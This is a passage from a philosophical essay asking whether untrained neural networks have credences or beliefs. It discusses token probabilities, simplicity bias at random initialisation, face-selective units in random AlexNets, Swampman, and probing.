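The model's indifference also applies only to tokens. A well-known weakness of the principle of indifference is that its results depend on how the possibilities are divided, and here the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides them. If every token has a probability of 1/V, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 1/V³, and an answer with one token fewer is V times as probable. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Equal confidence in the four options would give a loss of 2 bits per question. A model with equal token probabilities and a vocabulary of about 39,000 was no more accurate than chance, but its average loss was 40 bits because it so strongly favoured whichever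 option had the fewest tokens.

Perhaps the equal probabilities are a way of suspending judgement instead. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is an attitude towards a question, and that it requires more than having no belief either way. Someone who has never heard of Basingstoke has no belief about whether it has a cathedral, but they haven't suspended judgement about it, because they have never considered the question.

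Friedman also denies that suspending judgement is the same as having a middling credence. Someone with no evidence about any of 20 unrelated claims may suspend judgement on each of them, and also on whether all 20 are true. Yet a credence of one half in each claim would make their credence in all 20 about one in a million. A probability as small as 1/V therefore doesn't rule out suspended judgement, but it isn't evidence for it either. Friedman thinks suspending judgement requires an attitude to a question, and nothing in an untrained model treats the question of which token comes next as open.

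Some theorists represent ignorance with a range instead of a single number. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proposes that language models should output a lower and an upper credence for each claim, with a wide gap where they have no basis for a commitment. Wide ranges don't expose their holder to a sure loss as long as at least one coherent set of credences fits inside all of them. An ordinary softmax layer can't output a range, so it would give the same 1/V for a lottery known to be fair as for a text about which nothing is known.

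The remaining possibility is that the model has no attitude to the next token, just as a fair die has no credence of 1/6 that it will land on six. The untrained model is like the die in that its probabilities don't respond to evidence. A lottery player who hears that the winning number is even will rule out 17, but an untrained model that receives "The cat sat on the" has no tendency to make "mat" more probable than "triangle". If the model's output weights are zero, the text doesn't affect the probabilities. Otherwise, it changes them arbitrarily.

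One of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief-like state in a language model also supports this reading. The state must be accurate, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. An untrained model predicts text slightly worse than a uniform guesser, so it has no good performance for beliefs to explain.

Someone who thinks these first predictions are credences might reply that the initial state is a prior. A person who starts out ignorant also responds to evidence only later, and a network does this through training. Researchers do treat random initialisation as a prior over the functions a network might compute, but an untrained network is a single draw from that distribution and doesn't contain the whole of it.

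### From tokens to sentences

Even a trained model's probability for a token is not in itself a credence, because a credence is in something that can be true or false, such as "the cat is on the mat", and not in a single word like "mat". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers three rules for deriving credences from token probabilities, all of which begin by asking the model a question, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

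The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence. This leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which also express agreement. Adding up the probabilities of all the words of agreement fixes this, but some of the probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so agreement and disagreement don't add up to 1. The last rule therefore divides the total for agreement by the total for agreement and disagreement together. The paper rejects this rule too, because it leaves out answers like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Rewording the question can also change the result.

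*Are language models rational?* (2024) defends a version of the last rule:

credence in p = P(agreement) / (P(agreement) + P(disagreement))

where both probabilities are for replies to "Is it the case that p?" This is the best starting point for someone who thinks that untrained models have credences. The rule works for any proposition that we can put into a question, and it uses only the probabilities that the model itself produces. Those probabilities also control the one thing that a language model does, which is to produce text, much as a person's credences guide their bets. If that is all a credence has to do, an untrained model has one in every proposition we can ask about.

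However, applying the rule to an untrained model gives strange results. Suppose the output weights are zero and we count only the answers "yes" and "no". The model then has a credence of 0.5 that Paris is in France and 0.5 that it isn't, which is coherent. But it also has a credence of 0.5 that it is both raining and not raining. In a race between three horses, it gives each horse a 0.5 chance of being the sole winner. A bookmaker could sell the model a bet on each horse for 50 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that horse wins. The bookmaker would collect $1.50 and pay out only $1.

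Counting more words makes the problem worse. If we list three one-token words for agreement and two for disagreement, the model's credence in every proposition is 0.6, a number that depends only on the lengths of the lists. The model therefore has a credence of 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation.

With small random output weights, the model's credence in "yes" depends on the random seed instead of always being 0.5. In the smaller GPT-2 design, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" has a standard deviation of about 0.78. A draw one standard deviation in favour of "yes" gives a credence of 0.69, and an equally likely draw the other way gives 0.31. Adding "not" to the question would probably change the credence very little, because the internal states are similar even for different inputs and the two questions share nearly all their words.

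*Are language models rational?* doesn't extend the rule this far. It offers the ratio as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, if it has beliefs at all. It holds that models trained only to predict ordinary text generally don't have beliefs, because their internal states are correct when they match the training text, not when they are true. Further training that rewards truthful answers could change that. An untrained model has had neither kind of training.

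Whether an untrained model counts as nearly indifferent between tokens also depends on the temperature, a number set by the user that divides every logit before softmax. If one token's logit is 0.1 above another's, it is 1.1 times as probable at a temperature of 1 but about 22,000 times as probable at a temperature of 0.01. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* suggests that the natural setting is the one used in training, typically 1, because training adjusted the probabilities at that setting. An untrained model has not been trained at any temperature, so this reason for preferring one does not apply to it.

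Someone could avoid the problem of sentences by limiting the model's credences to propositions about the text itself. "The next token is 'mat'" is true or false, and the training loss scores the probability the model assigns to it. This is a plausible account of what a trained model's probabilities are about. But in an untrained model, only the programmer's list of tokens connects the highest logit to one word rather than another, as with the classifier's labels.

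## Regularities fixed by a network's design

The token an untrained language model favours depends on the random seed, but other features depend on the network's design. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others, and some regularities hold whatever the weights are. If an untrained network held general beliefs, such as that the world is simple or that siblinghood is symmetric, it might hold them through features like these.

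### One unit and sixteen functions

Consider a single unit with two inputs, each either 1 or −1. The unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each of the four possible input pairs can be assigned either output, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions from input pairs to outputs. Suppose random initialization sets w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = −0.2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Output |
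|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

This unit copies x₁ regardless of x₂, because the weight larger in magnitude always determines the sign of the sum. If w₁ had been −0.7, the unit would have reversed x₁. If w₂ had been larger in magnitude, the unit would have copied or reversed x₂. So only four of the 16 functions can occur. When both weights come independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, each of the four has probability 1/4.

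The other twelve functions have a probability of zero. One of them is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The unit can't compute it because reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the sum, so the unit must give opposite outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while exclusive-or has the same output for both.

The way the programmer codes the inputs matters too. If we write "false" as 0 instead of −1 in both the inputs and the output, six functions become possible. The unit has a 1/4 chance of always outputting 0, a 1/4 chance of computing "x₁ or x₂", and a 1/8 chance of computing each of the other four. This is the two-input case of a theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019). With n inputs of 0 or 1, the number of input patterns for which a random unit outputs 1 is equally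 likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. All 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different count. With seven inputs, a random unit therefore outputs 0 for every input pattern once in 128 draws on average. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven inputs were equally likely, that would happen about three times in 10³⁹ draws.

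### The bias towards simple functions

A single unit is lopsided partly because it can't compute most functions at all. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network that can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸. It had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. They drew its weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The counts closely fitted a simple rule:

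probability of the r-th most common function ≈ 1 / (89r)

Here 89 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. If the rule holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the most common function is about 10³⁹ times as probable as the rarest.

Each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and the common functions are simple in the sense that their lists compress well. The researchers' theory predicts that a function's probability is at most about 2^(b − aK), where K is the function's complexity and a and b are constants for the network. They argue that this is why trained networks do well on new data, since real-world patterns also tend to be simple.

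Chen, Gamst and Walker (2018), in *Knots in random neural networks*, found a similar effect by counting bends. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces that meet at bends. A network with five layers of 100 units could have about ten billion bends, but with random weights it has about 500, or one per unit.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the bias to test whether it matters for learning. In tanh networks, increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakens the bias. They trained networks at each setting on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the correct function was simple. This is because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At a standard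 deviation of 1, the probability of each function roughly halves with each bit, so simple and complex functions come up about equally often overall. At 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that most draws produce one. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, proves that efficient learning requires probabilities that fall off in proportion to 1/r, as in the rule above.

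The bias towards simplicity depends on a network's design. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks with random weights compute simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine activations, the functions become more complex as depth or weight size increases. Layer normalisation reduces complexity, as do residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Multiplying internal states together, as attention does, increases complexity. An untrained GPT-2 that extended a random token by always choosing the top prediction produced fairly repetitive text, and replacing its activation function with tanh or sine made the text less repetitive.

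Teney and colleagues also built a network without the bias toward simplicity, by adding up sine waves of every frequency with random strengths. Its random functions look like white noise, and it can be trained but is practically useless. But the bias isn't always an advantage. On the harder versions of a task that involved adding numbers and taking the remainder, ReLU networks fitted the training examples but failed on new ones, while some networks with other activations got the new ones right.

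### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

For very wide networks, mathematicians can describe the whole distribution over functions. Each output is a sum of many small, independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is normally distributed across random initializations. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that for one wide hidden layer, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly normal, which makes the network's function a draw from a Gaussian process. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended this to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017).

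The average output is zero for every input, so what distinguishes one design from another is how strongly its outputs for different inputs vary together. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, give formulas for several activation functions. For one wide layer of ReLU units without constants,

correlation = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) / π

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. For example, inputs with c = 0.9 have outputs with a correlation of 0.91.

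These correlations are enough to make predictions. Suppose we scale the outputs to have a standard deviation of 1 and learn that the right output for one input is 1. Our best estimate of the output for another input with c = 0.9 is then 0.91. Lee and colleagues used this method to classify handwritten digits and small photographs without training a network, and it often did better than trained networks.

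Transformers need a different theory. In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) prove that the output of an attention layer with a realistic number of heads (parallel attention units) doesn't approach a normal distribution as the layer gets wider. The output is normal only if the attention scores are held fixed, and those scores are random.

### Does a single network have the prior?

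A distribution over functions before any data is a prior, which Bayesians use to represent what someone thinks before seeing the evidence. Training also resembles updating on evidence. Suppose we draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits all the training examples. This selects functions exactly as Bayes' rule would, by ruling out those that don't fit and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how well this method would do compared with ordinary training. They found that the advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the number of training pictures rose from 30 to 300 to 600. So the prior can account for a good part of what trained networks get right.

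It is hard to call this prior a belief of the network because each network, like the untrained language model, is only one draw from the distribution. The unit with weights 0.7 and −0.2 copies x₁, and nothing in the unit shows that it was equally likely to copy x₂. We can't work out the prior from the weights, because the same two weights could come from different distributions. If an engineer had drawn w₁ from a normal distribution ten times as wide as the one for w₂, the probability of copying x₁ would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.25, but the unit could still have had these weights. If the prior were the unit's belief, two identical units could have different beliefs merely because of settings in the program that drew their weights.

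Teney and colleagues also trained networks with a design biased towards simplicity, starting from weights that computed a complex function. Training still didn't produce complex functions, so the bias depended on the design, not on the function the network computed at the start.

Even the Bayesian updating appears only across many networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starts on the same examples, and the results computed many different functions. Each trained network computes just one function, whereas a Bayesian who had seen those examples would divide their confidence among the functions that fit.

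This argument is weaker for wide networks. Daniely and colleagues prove that the similarities that define a wide network's Gaussian process can be estimated from one random draw of the network. If we list the outputs of all the hidden units for each of two inputs and compare the lists, their similarity is close to the value in the formula above. Quadrupling the number of units roughly halves the error. Someone with only this one network could therefore reconstruct much of the prior.

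A measure of similarity affects how far a correction for one input carries over to another, as the shared humidity weight did in the rain network, but it isn't yet a belief. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is there in the neural network before learning happens?* compares such structure to Leibniz's block of marble, whose veins make some statues easier to carve than others. Marble can favor some statues in this way without having opinions, just as a loaded die can favor some numbers.

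*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical chapter on an idealised method of prediction, gives a reason to doubt that a network's prior amounts to a belief that the world is simple, the most obvious content for such a belief. Simplicity depends on how we measure the length of a description, and every prediction method favours simplicity by some measure. So by a suitable measure, even Teney and colleagues' white-noise network would believe that the world is simple. The chapter treats a network's prior as an inductive assumption, which every workable learning method must have. A theorist can identify such an assumption by analysing the method, whether or not anything in the method represents it.

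### A sibling detector that ignores order

Regularities that hold for every setting of the weights avoid the problem about draws, because each individual network has them. The Alignment Forum post *Wittgenstein and ML* gives the example of a network that takes photographs of two children and returns the log-odds that they are siblings. It multiplies every number in the first photograph by every number in the second, weights each product and adds up the results. With only two numbers per photograph, the score is

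score = a₁₁x₁y₁ + a₁₂x₁y₂ + a₂₁x₂y₁ + a₂₂x₂y₂

Suppose Ana's photograph is (1, 2) and Ben's is (2, 1). One design has four free weights, and the other has three because it uses a₁₂ in place of a₂₁, which makes the weight matrix symmetric. The table shows a random draw of weights for each design. The sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

| Design | a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁, a₂₂ | Ana, then Ben | Ben, then Ana |
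|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 → 67% | 2.5 → 92% |
| Symmetric | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 3.1 → 96% | 3.1 → 96% |

The symmetric design would give matching answers for any weights and any two photographs. The free design's answers match only on average, because its mean score over many draws of the weights is zero in either order. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) proves a similar result for trained networks. If the training data include every transformed version of each example, the average of many very wide networks respects the symmetry exactly throughout training, although the individual networks generally don't.

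A free detector can learn the symmetry if we train it on every pair in both orders, but perhaps only for photographs like those in the training set. Suppose the third number for each photograph is 0 in every training example. The corrections to a₁₃ and a₃₁ are then always zero, so these weights keep their random starting values. The order of the children matters again on a new photograph whose third number isn't 0.

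Larger networks have a similar problem. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that seem to have learned a symmetry from their training data but don't respect it on new kinds of data. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) tested networks on rotated pictures and found that untrained convolutional networks were much more sensitive to rotation than trained ones, and that what the trained networks had learned partly carried over to other kinds of pictures. Training with a penalty for breaking the symmetry can close most of the gap. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), networks trained this way respected the symmetry about as well as networks that had it built in.

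*Wittgenstein and ML* defines a model's beliefs only by its outputs. By this definition, the symmetric detector believes that siblinghood is symmetric even before training. But so does a free detector whose weights are all zero, because it gives every pair of children a probability of 50%. If we renamed the free detector's output "the first child is the second child's parent", it would also believe that parenthood is symmetric.

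### Hinge beliefs and the early queen

The post bases its case partly on behaviour and partly on *On Certainty*, in which Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like the hinges on which a door turns. The post contrasts "free beliefs", such as that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, with "hinge beliefs", such as that the external world exists. It suggests that the symmetry is a free belief for a trained free detector and a hinge belief for the symmetric detector. Similarly, a map of England shows Manchester north of Portsmouth, though the mapmaker could have drawn it elsewhere. The map also shows England as roughly flat, as any map on a sheet of paper would.

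One argument for this reading is that people seem to have many beliefs they have never put into words, which philosophers call tacit. For example, you probably believed a minute ago that there were fewer than a thousand people in your kitchen. Dennett's chess program, mentioned earlier, is a similar case in a machine. The designer of a rival program told Dennett that this one "thinks it should get its queen out early", and the description is useful because an opponent can plan to chase the queen around the board. If the program can have this belief without any line of code that states it, perhaps the detector can too.

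However, the detector differs from both examples. You can work out that your kitchen doesn't hold a thousand people from your other beliefs, such as how big it is, but an untrained detector has no other beliefs about siblings from which to work out that siblinghood is symmetric. The chess program represents the queen and the board and compares early queen moves with alternatives, while the detector never compares a symmetric relation with an asymmetric one.

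Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, held that a mind must represent what it thinks, but that the rules by which it works may be built in without being represented. *Wittgenstein and ML* describes two logic programs that differ in this way. One stores the sentence "if x is y's sibling, then y is x's sibling" as an axiom. The other lacks that sentence but has a rule of inference that lets it infer "Ben is Ana's sibling" from "Ana is Ben's sibling". On Fodor's view, only the first program has a state that could be a belief that siblinghood is symmetric. The symmetric detector is like the second program but does even less in one respect, because it computes the score for Ben and Ana without using the score for Ana and Ben.

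The most serious objection to the hinge reading is that the detector can't represent the supposed belief. A person can say that the external world exists, draw conclusions from that, and understand what it would mean for it to be false. The detector can only produce scores for particular pairs. It also can't give up the symmetry, whereas people can revise even very basic assumptions. One commenter on the post cites general relativity, which led physicists to abandon the idea that space must be flat.

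A defender could reply that genuine hinges can't be given up either, and that Wittgenstein thought it odd even to say that one knows them. But this reply makes it less clear that hinges are beliefs. If they are beliefs because people can understand and state them, the detector's symmetry isn't one. If they are conditions that make belief and doubt possible, calling the symmetry a hinge doesn't make it a belief. Another commenter questions the human side of the comparison, doubting that "I am currently on Earth" is any more part of the brain's architecture than "101 is a prime number".

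The engineer who chose the symmetric design probably believes that siblinghood is symmetric, and this belief explains the design. Similarly, a printer's belief that a week has seven days explains why a calendar has seven columns, but the calendar has no beliefs about weeks.

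## Units that respond to faces before any training

Some untrained image networks contain units that respond more strongly to pictures of faces than to pictures of other things. Neuroscientists have found similar neurons in monkeys and think the brain uses them to detect faces. Unlike the symmetric sibling detector, then, these networks have internal states that might represent something. If the units do represent faces, a network with random weights can have at least one component of the belief that a face is present.

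### Face units in a random AlexNet

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for face-responsive units in AlexNet, a 2012 image network that neuroscientists use as a rough model of the brain's visual pathway. They discarded its three classification layers and drew the weights of its five convolutional layers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. The fifth layer applies 256 filters at 13 × 13 positions, which gives 43,264 units when each filter at each position is counted separately.

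The greyscale test pictures showed faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The researchers matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, so that a unit couldn't respond more to faces just because they were brighter or larger. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to 200 faces than to any other class (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units in the fifth layer, or about 0.6%, met this criterion, while the first two layers had almost none.

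If no unit distinguished faces from anything else, at most about 22 units would pass by chance, so testing thousands of units doesn't by itself explain the result. But a unit doesn't have to be very selective to pass. With 200 pictures per class, a unit passes if it responds more strongly to a randomly chosen face than to a randomly chosen chair about 60% of the time, and likewise for the other classes. Many units exceeded this minimum, and their average selectivity was similar to that of face-selective neurons in monkeys.

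The units responded more to whole faces than to parts of faces. They responded no more to scrambled faces, or to pictures that kept a face's texture but lost its layout, than to other objects. They also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones. Face units appeared whether the spread of the random weights was 5% or 200% of the standard value.

### How random weights produce a face unit

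A small invented example shows how this can happen. Divide each picture into a top, middle and bottom strip, and write 1 for a bright strip and −1 for a dark one. Suppose a typical face is (1, −1, 1), with a dark strip at the eyes, a typical flower is (−1, 1, −1), and a typical chair is (1, 1, −1). A unit's response is a weighted sum of the strips. If each weight is randomly 1 or −1, three of the eight possible draws are:

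| Weights | Response to face | Response to flower | Response to chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| −1, 1, −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The first draw of weights gives a face unit because the weights happen to match the layout of a face. The other two draws give a flower unit and a chair unit in the same way. In a layer with thousands of units, some will match each common layout.

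Real units combine several layers of such sums, but Baek and colleagues' results fit this picture. Other objects had selective units too. Among the selective units whose preferred images the researchers reconstructed, 465 responded most to faces and 772 to horns. They also tested the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found selective units for 39, including a flower called the gazania. Classes whose pictures produced similar internal states tended to have more selective units. The researchers think this favours objects with a simple layout, such as faces.

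### Do the face units hold up?

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, report a conflicting result. They tested 20 untrained networks, five random initializations of each of four designs, including AlexNet. None met their strict criterion for selectivity across faces, bodies and scenes, whereas trained networks reliably did. A looser criterion identified some selective units, but their preferences didn't consistently hold for a separate set of pictures. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that category selectivity requires training.

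The disagreement is partly about where to set the threshold. If responses are normally distributed, the strict criterion requires a face to get a stronger response than, say, a scene about 66% of the time, and the looser criterion requires about 57%. Baek and colleagues' 60% lies in between. The failure to carry over to new pictures is more worrying. Baek and colleagues found strong responses to faces from other collections, but those collections contained only faces, so the preference for faces over objects may depend partly on the particular objects in the original set.

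In a similar study, *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) looked for filters that responded most strongly to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photographs. They counted only filters that favoured the same category in two collections of photographs. From the fifth layer onwards, a network trained to recognise objects had more of these filters than a network with random weights. So untrained networks probably do contain units that respond slightly more strongly to faces, but they do so less reliably than the name "face unit" suggests.

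### Units that respond to number

Baek's group also reported that some units in untrained networks respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), this tuning arises when a unit combines signals from earlier units, some of which respond more strongly as the number of dots increases and others less strongly.

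Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found such units again. In AlexNet's fifth layer, 7.7% of units were number-selective before training and 5.7% after training on photographs. A classifier trained on the layer's responses picked the picture with more dots 84.5% of the time for the untrained network and 85.4% for the trained one. The networks differed more on a harder task, in which the classifier had to pick the picture with the larger proportion of white dots even though that picture contained fewer white dots in total. It was right 49.9% of the time with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one.

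Zhang and Wu (2020) had already argued in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that number-selective units are a product of testing too few pictures. With 336 pictures, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed the usual test, but the share fell rapidly as they added more. A unit passes if its response depends significantly on the number of dots but not on the style of the picture, such as whether the dots' total area is fixed. If the units ignored both, only about 1% would pass by luck. Adding pictures makes it easier to detect even a slight dependence on style, which disqualifies a unit. Their criticism is therefore only partly right, because the falling share suggests that the units respond to number together with size, shape and spacing, not that they ignore number.

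The test for face units doesn't require a unit to be unaffected by anything, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. Counting selective units is also a poor way to measure how much information a layer contains. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) trained a network to judge the number of objects in a picture. It learned the task fairly well, although only 19 of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer passed the test for number selectivity.

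### Information about faces

Baek and colleagues next tested whether the face units' responses were enough to detect faces. They used a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how to weight its inputs to separate two groups. They trained it on the network's responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures, then tested it on new ones. With 465 face units, it did about as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer, and much better than with the same number of units that had no preference. The information came from the random layers, but the classifier needed labelled pictures to learn how to use it.

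The classifier also detected faces about as well when it used only the units that responded most strongly to hands, horns, flowers or chairs. This is because a weak response from a horn unit is some evidence that the picture shows something else, perhaps a face. A single unit can therefore carry information about faces, horns and flowers. If carrying information about faces were enough to represent them, horn units would represent faces too, and so would the pixels of the original photograph, which contain all the information that any layer of the network could extract.

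A representation also has to be capable of being wrong. If a short circuit rings a doorbell when nobody is at the door, the ring doesn't carry the information that someone is there. It is still a false alarm, because people install doorbells to signal visitors. Fred Dretske, a leading representationalist, used this idea of function to explain how a physical state can misrepresent something.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that an organism represents P if one of its parts has the function of being in a certain state only when P is true, and is in that state. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria towards deeper water and away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them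 up towards the oxygen instead. The internal magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is, because their function is to point towards it.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argues that a part's proper function is what earlier parts of its kind did that helps explain why the part exists. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A part can also have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though most sperm never do.

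If one of Baek and colleagues' face units responded strongly to a chair, that would be a mistake only if the unit were supposed to respond to faces, and nothing in its history makes that so. The program that drew its weights would also have kept them if they had produced a chair unit. Engineers choose the spread of the weights for a reason unrelated to faces. The researchers picked out the face units afterwards, as someone might look through photographs of clouds and keep the ones that resemble faces.

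Training doesn't necessarily preserve the face units. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which include faces but have no "face" label, the units became less selective on average. Adding a labelled class of faces made them more selective.

### Swampman and the lucky draw

Donald Davidson's 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind" describes an extreme case of two identical systems with different histories. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by pure coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts. It can't recognise the friends, for instance, because it has never met them.

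A neural network could have a similar double. Suppose one AlexNet learns to detect faces, and a random draw gives another AlexNet exactly the same weights. Even if each of the network's roughly 60 million weights had a one-in-ten chance of landing close enough, the chance of a full match would be one in 10 to the power of 60 million. The two networks would produce the same output for every picture, but on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, only the trained one represents faces. Millikan had accepted the same conclusion about an accidental double of a person three years before Davidson's paper.

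A network can have a function without going through training itself. A downloaded copy of a trained network has its weights because they worked in the original, so it can inherit the original's functions. An engineer could also keep drawing random weights until one draw detected faces, and use that network for this reason. Its ability to detect faces would then explain why it was still in use, so selection could give it that function without any training.

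Other philosophers say that what a state represents depends on what it does now. On this view, Swampman believes that his house is nearby, because he has a state that leads him there when he wants to go home and makes him say "yes" when someone asks if it is. A psychologist could predict his behaviour in the same way as Davidson's. It is hard to see how a past event that left no trace could affect this explanation.

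Supporters of this view still need to explain error. They could use Robert Cummins's account, which defines a part's function as its contribution to what the whole system can do. Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping it helps keep him alive. Likewise, the accidental AlexNet's face units have the function of helping it detect faces, so they malfunction when they respond to a chair and make the network answer "face".

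Jerry Fodor also thought that a state could represent something without the right history. On his theory, a thought of a horse is about horses even if a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it. This is because cows can cause the thought only because horses do, and not the other way round. Baek and colleagues reconstructed the images that their units responded to most strongly, which were blurry patterns with a face-like layout. The units responded even more strongly to these patterns than to real faces. Faces seem to activate the units only because they resemble the pattern, so on Fodor's theory the units would represent the pattern, if anything, and not faces.

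Philosophers who think beliefs depend on history, including Millikan and David Papineau, reply that our intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence. They want to discover what beliefs actually are, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water wouldn't refute the chemists. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker for networks than for people. Engineers can copy, edit and restart networks, so cases that are fanciful for animals may come up in practice.

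We can decide about the face units in an ordinary untrained network without settling this dispute. Swampman lacks a history, but his inner states are connected to each other and to his behaviour just as Davidson's were. The face units lack both the history and the connections. Baek and colleagues removed the layers after these units. If those layers had stayed in place with random weights, a strong response to a face would have raised or lowered the scores of arbitrary labels. The units therefore don't represent faces on either kind of account. At most, a strong response is a weak indicator that the picture shows a face.

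Liu and colleagues gave their trained network a new output layer, trained that layer to recognise emotions, and then switched off the units that preferred a particular emotion. In the most extreme case, this cut the network's recognition score by 80%. Switching off randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Switching off the face units in an untrained AlexNet couldn't impair face detection in this way, because the untrained network can't detect faces.

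### Adding the classifier

There is a stronger case that the units represent faces once the classifier is attached. Dretske thought learning can give an indicator a function by connecting it to behaviour because of what it indicates. The classifier's training did something like this. It put positive weight on some units because they responded more strongly to faces, so when one of them responds to a chair and this leads the classifier to answer "face", the unit's response is an error. The units can also count as representing faces on accounts based on present causal role, since they now help the system detect faces. AlexNet's own random weights have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from the trained classifier.

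This would still not amount to a belief. For Fodor, someone believes P if they have a representation of P that is available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what they want. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that such a representation is in the person's "belief box". A person who sees a face at the window may conclude that someone is outside and go to the door. The classifier only produces a label, and the system has no goals and draws no conclusions from it.

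Fodor also argued that the representations behind beliefs have parts that can be rearranged. Anyone who can believe that the river is north of the mountain can normally also believe that the mountain is north of the river. Some philosophers think these representations are more like maps than sentences, but maps also have parts that can be rearranged. A face unit's response is a single number, which can be higher or lower but has no parts to rearrange into a different thought about faces.

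Dretske's standard for belief depends less on language. He required an integrated set of representational systems that the creature acquired partly by learning associations and that can guide its behaviour. The bacteria in his example fail this test, although their magnets represent something. Dretske thought exactly how rich the set must be was largely a matter of terminology, but a random network with one trained classifier falls well short, because it has learned a single association and can only use it to label pictures.

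## Readable features inside untrained language models

The classifier that picked out faces from a random AlexNet's responses is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property of an input from a network's internal state alone. To look for beliefs in a language model, researchers run many true and false statements through it, record the internal state at the last token of each, and train a probe to sort the true from the false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from brain scans whether people believe a claim they are thinking about. Probes often succeed on untrained models too.

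### Probes and random baselines

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many properties they could read from networks' internal states, such as sentence length and grammatical categories. Results from random networks soon made these findings harder to interpret. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reports that one untrained sentence encoder did very well on such tests, partly because its word embeddings came from a trained model. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random encoders captured word order and came close to trained ones on some tasks.

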